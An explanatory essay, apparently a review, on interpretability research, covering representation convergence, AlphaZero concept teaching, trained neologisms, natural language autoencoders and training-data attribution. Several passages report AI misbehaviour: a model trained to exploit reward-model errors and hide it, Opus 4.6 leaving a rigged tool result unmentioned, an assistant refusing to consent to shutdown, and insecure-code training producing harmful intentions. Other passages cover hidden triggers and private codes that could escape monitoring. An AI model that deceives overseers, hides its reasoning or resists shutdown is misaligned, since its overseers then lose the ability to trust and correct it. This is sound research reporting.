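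Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pictures, so an item's nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an agreement of 0.135 for one pair of models on this set, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When the neighbours were drawn from 15 million items, the agreement fell to 0.008. In a set that large, an image network might match a photograph of a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. Both models would still place the car among other cars, but they would organise those cars differently.

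Researchers still disagree about how much convergence there is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming". In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies reach different conclusions partly because some use stricter tests than others. Ten neighbours out of 15 million must be much more alike than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, and that the trend in global agreement kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They regard global convergence as an open question.

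### What agreement between models leaves open

Strong convergence between models would not show that people share the models' concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could learn the same distinction even if people have no adequate description of it. Othello is a mild example. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. If all seven represent the pieces as "mine" and "yours", their features would match just as closely even while researchers were still looking for "black" and "white".

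Comparisons between networks and people are better evidence of whether their concepts match. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks and people judged image similarity in much the same way, and others that found similarities between networks and brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a testable prediction that larger and more broadly trained models should match brain data more closely if brains share the representation that models are approaching. Hewitt and colleagues, however, expect the gap between people's concepts and systems' concepts to widen as systems surpass people, because people don't yet know how to do what such systems can do.

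Even a close match wouldn't settle what a system's states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed about minds. A state that becomes active when a dog appears, but also when a horse appears in bad light, could represent dogs, or it could represent dogs and badly lit horses. Two systems could respond identically in all these cases, so comparing the systems can't show which it is. Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state, which is a reason to study mechanisms as well as similarities.

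The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background could sort photographs into the same two groups as a zoologist, as long as every wolf stood in snow and every husky on grass. Researchers would have to test both on an exception, such as a husky in snow, to find out that the two were using different concepts.

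## Can people learn or translate concepts that only the system has?

A developer who learns that a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos can understand that explanation immediately, because people already have the concept of snow. A learned system might also sort its inputs by something nobody has a word for. Whether people could then understand its outputs depends on why they have no word for it.

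Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two overlapping sets of concepts. C_M contains those available to a machine, and C_H contains those available to the person trying to interpret it. If C_H included everything in C_M, the interpreter could grasp each of the machine's concepts immediately. The difficulty comes from the machine concepts that the interpreter lacks, written C_M \ C_H.

Some concepts that only the system has may just be unfamiliar to people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, and an English speaker could learn the difference from a paint chart. Other concepts may need a long explanation. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that develops over time through shared experience and sometimes mixes love with hate. "Affection" is a poor translation, but a paragraph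 can come close. An alien concept would matter to the system's behaviour, but people could not understand it however long they studied it or however well it was explained.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

People have studied chess for centuries, and machines now play it much better than any person, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack but could learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. AlphaZero might also have concepts of its own. In 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators, and people still discuss the idea behind it.

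Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one without naming it in advance, they used the program's own ranking of plans. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it rated best and a clearly worse one from the same position. If a concept motivates the better plan, it should be more strongly present throughout that plan, so they looked for a list of numbers v such that

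v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every move t in the plan

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse plan, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Of the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total size, so most of its entries are zero.

Suppose there are only two neurons. The better plan gives the activations (3, 5) and then (4, 2), while the worse plan gives (1, 5) and then (2, 3). The list (1, 0) scores the better plan 3 and then 4, and the worse plan 1 and then 2, so it passes. The list (0, 1) fails at the second move, where it scores the better plan 2 and the worse plan 3. A list of zeros would also meet the condition as written, so a useful list has to score the better plan strictly higher. When a plan was meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.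 They also compared the better plan with worse ones that branched off a few moves later, which made a list less likely to pass by accident.

A direction found this way might still represent a concept that people already know, or one that is useless. To check that a concept was new, the researchers compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games, and kept only concepts that contained information particular to AlphaZero's games. To check that a concept was teachable, they showed example positions to another AI program that didn't know it. The program had to improve faster on similar positions than it did with examples based on a random direction.

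In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The retreat takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that any such label oversimplifies it.

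According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, the researchers tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has won a world championship title of some kind. The researchers tested how well the grandmasters found the right moves, showed them what AlphaZero played in positions that illustrated a concept, and tested them again. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

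Four grandmasters are enough to show that people can learn a concept absent from human games, if learning the concept caused their improvement. Comparing the same players before and after the teaching can't firmly establish that it did. They may have learned something more general, such as to expect slow and surprising moves from AlphaZero. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped rule this out.

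We also can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The researchers had discarded the concepts that another program failed to learn from examples, and their pupils were some of the strongest chess players in the world. Casual players might learn nothing from the same positions.

The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words, but the grandmasters still learned them from examples. Learning a concept is therefore different from translating it, and people may manage one without the other.

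### A new word for a machine concept

People who have learned a concept from examples still need a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. They accept that existing words could probably describe any concept, but a paragraph-long description is awkward to repeat and hard to combine with other words. English speakers could manage without the word "house", but they would have trouble forming "houseboat" and "courthouse". A successful new word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

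A language model receives each token as its own list of numbers, called an embedding. To make a new word, the researchers add a token with a new embedding and use it in ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe followed by a request that the answer be of the new kind. For each prompt, they supply one answer that fits the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the fitting answers. Because the other weights don't change, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

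Such a word can convey a human concept to a model. When the researchers asked Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Adding a word trained to mean "different from the previous answer" made its guesses much more varied.

A word can also help people learn about a machine concept. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely good_M" or "extremely not good_M", Gemma scored these 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused, and its reply cited hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, and anyone can discover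 this by using the word and reading the results, though they still have to work out for themselves what good_M means.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model. They trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones, and measured how much of the intended change each word produced:

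gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

The words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, used a stronger model to condense Gemma's replies into an instruction, and put that instruction in the prompt instead of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83 per cent on average, although the researchers had not trained Gemma on descriptions of the words.

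Oddly, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to an English speaker, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That closed 65 per cent of the gap to the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. This one is unfamiliar but not alien, since a reader can learn what it does from a single sentence.

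Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the same effect as the word, which is weaker than having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers included instructions to sound enthusiastic and slightly confused, or to reply with a random string of characters. It closed 127 per cent of the gap because its answers scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but a random string is wrong in a different way from a plausible mistake. Descriptions can also lose most of a word's effect. A word trained to make Gemma say "like" very often closed the whole gap, while its description closed only 32 per cent.

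The researchers chose most of these concepts themselves, so they already knew what the words should mean. A near exception was a word for answers that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the trained word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples. The researchers could define this property in a sentence, but people would struggle to tell by reading which of two answers had it.

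### From activations to sentences and back

To train a new word for a concept, researchers need examples of that concept. With a natural language autoencoder, they don't have to choose a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this tool at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, then tests the text by trying to recover the activation from it.

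The tool consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and produces a new list of numbers. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. The quantity that both copies are trained to reduce is

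L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructed one. The bars and the square mean taking the difference between the two lists, squaring each entry and adding up the results. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that predicted the average for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

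Untrained copies don't work for this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training the two copies together then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

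In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had found that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already represented this rhyme before it began the second line.

To test whether this mattered to the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. The model then wrote a line ending in "a ferocious mouse".

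This worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter more at a different layer or be spread over several tokens.

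In the couplet experiment, an activation made from text about mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 instructions in which even numbers earned a reward, then a user's request for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not introduced any word for the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

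### Can readers trust the descriptions?

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, or even that it makes sense. The training doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the variance explained kept rising, because the two copies had in effect developed a private code.

Readable text could also contain a code, for instance in its choice of synonyms or the order of its points. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly after each change, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

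A description can be informative in its ordinary meaning and still contain false statements. Some descriptions of the couplet included quotes from earlier text that wasn't in the prompt. The verbaliser also described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a court chronicle that the passage never named. This mistake could still have helped the reconstructor, because the chronicle belongs to the right subject. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved.

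Readers have some clues about which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to test whether any single claim was true.

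These findings all concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. A claim about the model's plans or suspicions needs other evidence. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a software tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Circuit tracing supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

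The warm start may also influence what the descriptions contain, because the verbaliser first learned from Opus 4.5's guesses, in familiar terms, about what a language model would attend to. If the model under study used a concept with no English name, the verbaliser would still have to write in English. It might use the nearest familiar idea, as a translator might write "affection" for *jeong*, and readers couldn't tell from the text that some of the meaning was missing.

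Between 20 and 40 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. Some of this may be noise, and some may be information that the verbaliser can't put into words. A small share of the variance can still matter a lot, as it does with the J-space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour even though other methods could detect it. But a trigger can be as simple as a particular phrase, so people may easily understand a concept that a model can't verbalise.

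### Explanatory Optimism

The tools described so far are useful only if people can understand enough of what the tools find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can do so the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some class of complexity, though they may need a lot of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, people can understand *most* of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both forms as conjectures, without arguing that either is true. They argue that research on the mechanisms of networks depends on at least the weak form, since researchers could hardly proceed if most of a model's concepts were beyond their understanding.

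They compare the strong form to the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can run, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some intelligences are universal in a similar way, so that each can understand whatever the others understand.

This comparison leaves out a step, because someone who worked through a full computational trace by hand would still not understand the output. Optimists therefore need a reason to think that understanding, like calculation, is universal. The evidence from the grandmasters supports this a little, but only for one game and for concepts the researchers had selected as teachable.

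The strong form is also hard to refute while nobody has defined the class of complexity. If someone found a concept that seemed permanently beyond people, a defender could reply that the system belonged to a higher class. The weak form makes a smaller claim, but "most" may leave out what a particular person wants to know. Researchers might understand 95 per cent of a lender's decisions but be unable to explain the refusal an applicant asks about.

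### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue the opposite. They use the term "xeno-representation", from the Greek for "foreign", for a distinction that a model uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. They first argue from set theory that people can describe only some of the properties a network's internal states could have.

In the argument, a property is any set of states, namely those in which the property holds, and a description is a finite string of symbols. Someone could in principle list all such strings from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. If the network has infinitely many possible states, we can match each description on the list with a different state. We can then build a new set by going through these pairs, leaving a state out if its description applies to it and putting it in if the description doesn't.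 The new set differs from every described set in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. Since the list contains every finite description, some properties have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses any of these properties. In theory, a room could have infinitely many temperatures, so there are sets of temperatures that nobody could describe. A thermostat uses only one set, the temperatures below 20 degrees. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary divisions that a model doesn't use, and say that only experiments can show which ones it does use.

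Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A network with N states has 2^N properties, so one with three states has eight. A person could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but for a large network the list would be too long to write out. Pierucci and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim that, for finite networks, compact descriptions cover only a small part of the possible properties.

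A counting argument reveals little about the distinctions a trained network computes. If some part of a network separates one group of states from another, the weights and the code already describe that separation exactly, once someone has identified the part. Every distinction the network computes therefore has a finite description, far shorter than a list of states. People can't understand that description, but counting can't show whether there is a shorter one in terms they would understand.

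The argument also assumes that people learn a concept from a description of it. The grandmasters learned from example positions, so people could learn a concept even if it had no usable description.

### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on counting. They distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can designate a representation if they specify which one they mean, perhaps by its coordinates or the procedure that finds it. To interpret it, they must say what distinction it encodes.

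Suppose a lender's network has a component that is active for one applicant in fifty. Switching it off turns most of those applicants' refusals into approvals, and this also holds for new applicants. Random changes of the same size don't do this. Researchers would then know where the component is and how it affects decisions, but they might not know what these applicants have in common.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for roughly this kind of evidence. A good candidate would be stable across many inputs and have specific effects when researchers intervened on it, yet every attempt to label it would give weak or inconsistent results. They have not reported finding one, and their examples are hypothetical. In one example, a component responds to a deceptive promise, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a "deceptive cadence" in music, where the expected final chord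 doesn't arrive. People might label all three "a surprise", but the model could be grouping them by something more exact.

Even a confirmed xeno-representation might not be alien. Pierucci and colleagues define the term by the concepts people have available, and they hope researchers can partly translate some xeno-representations and eventually understand them. An alien concept would have to be one that people could never understand, which is much harder to establish because no number of failed attempts to interpret a concept would rule out a later success. Researchers' failure to interpret component 4,017, for example, might only mean that nobody had thought of the right label, as with the Othello board before someone tried "mine" and "yours".

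In the meantime, people can make some use of a representation that they can locate but not interpret. The lender could switch off component 4,017, or send every application that activates it to a loan officer. A regulator might accept either as a safeguard. But neither would help an applicant who wanted to know why she was refused, because "your application activated component 4,017" gives her nothing to correct or dispute.

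### Patterns that people can't see

Some evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog can look unchanged to people while the network labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network may be responding to real information rather than simply malfunctioning.

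"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which researchers altered a large collection of photographs so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, all the labels would have looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on this collection did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The visible animals in the altered photographs could not have taught it to recognise cats, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, and similar patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

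These patterns influence the network's answers, but people can't perceive them. Hewitt and colleagues cite adversarial examples as one reason to doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. But people can understand things they can't perceive. For example, people can't see the ultraviolet markings on flowers that guide bees to nectar, but cameras can turn them into visible colours and biologists can explain what they are for. Something similar might be possible for a network's faint patterns.

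The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are proper objects of scientific study or only artefacts of how networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare in a photograph comes from the camera, but someone who knows how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun was. If a network's patterns are artefacts of this kind, people would have to understand both cats and the network to make sense of them.

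An explanation in familiar terms may be incomplete. Most people would accept the ears and whiskers as the reason a network labelled a photograph "cat", and those features may well have contributed. But the network gives the same label to an altered photograph of a dog, which has neither a cat's ears nor its whiskers.

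## What does a system's training history explain?

The network that labels an altered dog "cat" learned the faint patterns it responds to from its training photographs. Training data can also explain behaviour that anyone would notice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Researchers had to examine both the model's activations and its training data to find out why.

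### A reply in Russian

In February 2026, Anthropic described one such exchange in the model's system card, a report that developers publish with a new model. A user wrote in English that it was three in the morning, they couldn't sleep, and they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian.

The word "vodka" came too late in the message to be the first cue for Russian, though it is the most obvious one. The researchers used a tool that describes activations in English, and its descriptions mentioned Russian from the word "next", several words before "vodka". At "sitting", the description included "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder component for Russia also became active at "next". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published a fuller account in May, replaced "vodka" with "champagne"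 and still got a reply in Russian.

In each of five conversations that switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever named any other foreign language. The model seemed to have a fixed representation of the user as a non-native English speaker.

This suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the users' messages in some conversations into English but left the replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found such data.

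The readings explain why this prompt led to a Russian reply when other prompts led to Korean or Spanish. They don't explain why the model would switch languages at all, since an assistant could take someone for a Russian speaker and still answer in English. The training data explains the switch, because traces of translation in the mismatched conversations were a clue to the language of the reply, and training would have strengthened any tendency to act on them. But no one could have predicted from the data alone that the model would find such a trace in "Mom is sleeping in the next".

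Fraser-Taliente and colleagues predicted what the faulty data would look like before they found it, which is good evidence for their account. The direct test would be to retrain the model without that data and see whether the switching stops, but they do not report doing this. Researchers could also directly test whether the internal state for "Russian" causes the switch, by suppressing it and seeing whether the reply stays in English.

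### Tinbergen's questions

Biologists have long separated these two kinds of explanation. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about why an animal behaves as it does: what mechanism produces the behaviour, how it developed during the animal's life, how it evolved, and how it helps the animal survive. A chaffinch sings in spring because longer days change its hormones, which act on its brain. It sings its particular song because it heard older chaffinches when it was young. Both explanations can be true, since the first describes the mechanism and the second describes how the behaviour developed.

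Training resembles an animal's development because it shapes a single system, but it also resembles evolution because it keeps changes that worked. The comparison is useful mainly because it stops people from treating how the mechanism works and how it arose as competing explanations.

Similar outputs can have different origins. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited instructions from a company called Jones Foods when it was asked about animal welfare in a certain format. It had received no such instructions, and the company exists only in a fictional scenario from a research paper. Anthropic believes that the model learned this from many transcripts that were released with the paper but do not mention it. An early version of Opus 4.6 also cited the fictional instructions, although it never followed them. Descriptions of its activations often referred to December 2024, when the paper appeared. This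 suggests that Opus 4.6 had also learned about the paper itself, which nobody could have inferred from the Jones Foods remarks alone.

Investigators can also look for the origin in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its pre-training data included invented documents about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Post-training then taught it to exploit most of those errors and hide this. Agents that could search only the pre-training data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from post-training, and mostly searched there. Some agents found the root cause without any training data, by reading descriptions of the model's activations.

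### Removing one example

In the language-switching case, researchers knew from the readings what to look for. Data attribution is meant to find the important training examples without that knowledge, by estimating how much each one contributed to an output.

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on an output is leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers remove the example, retrain the model, and see how the output changes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this requires a new training run for every example, which is too expensive for a large language model. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining.

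Take a model that consists of one number, θ, and always predicts that number. If its training examples are 2, 4 and 9 and it minimises the average squared error, training settles on their mean, 5. Without the 9, it would have settled on 3, so removing that example shifts the prediction by −2.

An influence function asks how the model would change if the example counted very slightly less, and assumes that it would go on changing at the same rate until the example was gone. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, this comes to

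shift in weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here N is the number of examples. ∇L(z) is the slope of the error on example z, which measures how fast that error changes as the weights change. H is the curvature of the average error, or how fast its slope changes. For the 9, the error is (θ − 9)², so its slope at θ = 5 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The curvature is 2. The estimate is therefore

(1/3) × (1/2) × (−8) = −1.33

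This estimate has the right sign but is a third too small, because it uses only the rate at which the prediction first changes. As the weight on the 9 falls, the 2 and the 4 make up a growing share of the total weight, so each further reduction moves the prediction more than the last. With 1,000 examples instead of three, the estimate would be off by only a tenth of 1 per cent.

To get from the weights to an output f, researchers multiply by the slope of that output:

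shift in output ≈ (1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In a network, H is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 52 billion weights would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the weights. Developers usually stop training before reaching one, and many different settings may fit the data equally well. Unlike in the example of the mean, more data doesn't fix these problems.

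Even exact leave-one-out results can mislead. Suppose 500 documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although the model learned the fact from them. Deleting one mismatched conversation would probably not have stopped Opus 4.6 from answering in Russian, but deleting all of them might have. Retraining also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, which can change an output more than removing one example does.

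### What attribution finds in language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with the reply but had little else to do with it. One was a news story about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Another influential text described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

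The researchers took this as evidence that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that such replies imitate characters in the training data rather than result from sophisticated planning. They also found that a training text had almost no influence if it mentioned the relevant phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and reply.

The study covered only part of the reply's history. Post-training had helped to produce the assistant that wrote it, but the influence estimates applied only to the pre-trained model. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the pre-training data, and they warned that influence functions are a poor match for the results of actually retraining a neural network. The functions estimate something closer to the effect of a small adjustment around the finished weights.

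In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test on much smaller models. They trained one model on the full text and a second on the same text after removing every sentence they could find that contained a particular construction, such as "There are few cars". If only the first model handled the construction correctly, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked whether those sentences ranked highest in the influence estimates.

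The results varied widely. For "there are" sentences, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For words like "himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, although a simple search for matching words found relevant sentences every time. For facts, such as which country Paris is in, no method got above 35 per cent. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top examples for a fact named only one of the two things involved, and 19 per cent named both.

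Some of the other examples may have influenced the output, so they shouldn't all be counted as errors. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", and a text that mentions only Paris can make the model more likely to answer "Paris". In one case, removing the sentences about Warsaw from the training data led a model to correctly name Prague as the Czech capital, which it had previously got wrong. A full account of the original mistake would therefore include the sentences about Warsaw, even though they were true.

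Other recent work also shows that attribution is difficult. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing training examples or changing their weight. More exact methods, such as MAGIC, need a lot of computation to explain many outputs separately. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces that computation, but its largest language model has 92 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 30,000 times as many.

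Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from an output the model has produced. They train the model slightly towards and away from that output, and see which training texts the model then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but call attribution a fundamental open problem.

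The choice of attribution method can also affect who gets credit or blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could keep trying methods until one supported their claim. For example, a publisher seeking payment for its articles and a developer who denied relying on them could each find an estimate that supported its position.

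### Leftovers from earlier in training

An influence score treats training as a collection of examples, but training is also a sequence of stages. In the essay *Interpretability Creationism*, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra criticised researchers for studying finished networks as if they had appeared all at once. She argued that they risk the same mistake as biologists who ignore evolution and invent a purpose for every feature of an animal, including useless remnants of its ancestors.

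For example, many image networks contain neurons that respond mostly to one class of picture, such as dogs. Researchers found that switching these neurons off in a finished network did little harm, even though they look important. In 2023, Ranadive, Saphra and colleagues looked at earlier stages of training and found that the neurons appeared within the first few passes through the data, then became less common. Suppressing this selectivity early on made the network train badly, while suppressing it later hardly changed the final accuracy. Someone who saw only the finished network could discover that the neurons did little, but not why they were there.

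Developers often save a network's weights at intervals during training, and researchers can use these checkpoints to watch a mechanism form. Chen, Saphra and colleagues (2023) found that a language model like BERT abruptly began to direct its attention along grammatical relations, for example from a verb to its object, and became better at grammar soon afterwards. Timing alone wouldn't show that the first change led to the second, so the researchers also trained models while suppressing the attention pattern, and these failed to develop the same grammatical abilities. But suppressing it only briefly produced a better model in the end, apparently because the pattern had been competing with other useful ones.

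A system can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms at different points in training. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic. The network first memorised the answers to its training sums, then gradually built a general method while still getting those sums right, and finally lost most of what it had memorised. Its correct answer to a particular training sum therefore has a different explanation early in training than late in training.

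Training stages also complicate data attribution. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that the influence of one example on another can rise sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage to the next. While a network is learning to tell birds from fish, a sentence about robins might improve its predictions about penguins. Later, when it is learning which birds fly, the same sentence might make those predictions worse. A single influence score for the whole of training would hide both effects.

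### The Assistant as a character

The largest change between stages of a language model's training is from pre-training to post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea, which several people had proposed before, that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model learns these personas because predicting the text of novels, speeches and online arguments requires learning how different kinds of people talk and behave. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves.

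If the Assistant persona is based partly on the people whose writing the model was trained on, that would explain some outputs that otherwise look like malfunctions. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". It is hard to see why post-training would have rewarded that wording, but a persona based partly on people who wrote about human evolution would tend to use their words.

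The account also predicts what a training example will teach. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt, because training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on the same replies did not do this when the training prompts asked for insecure code.

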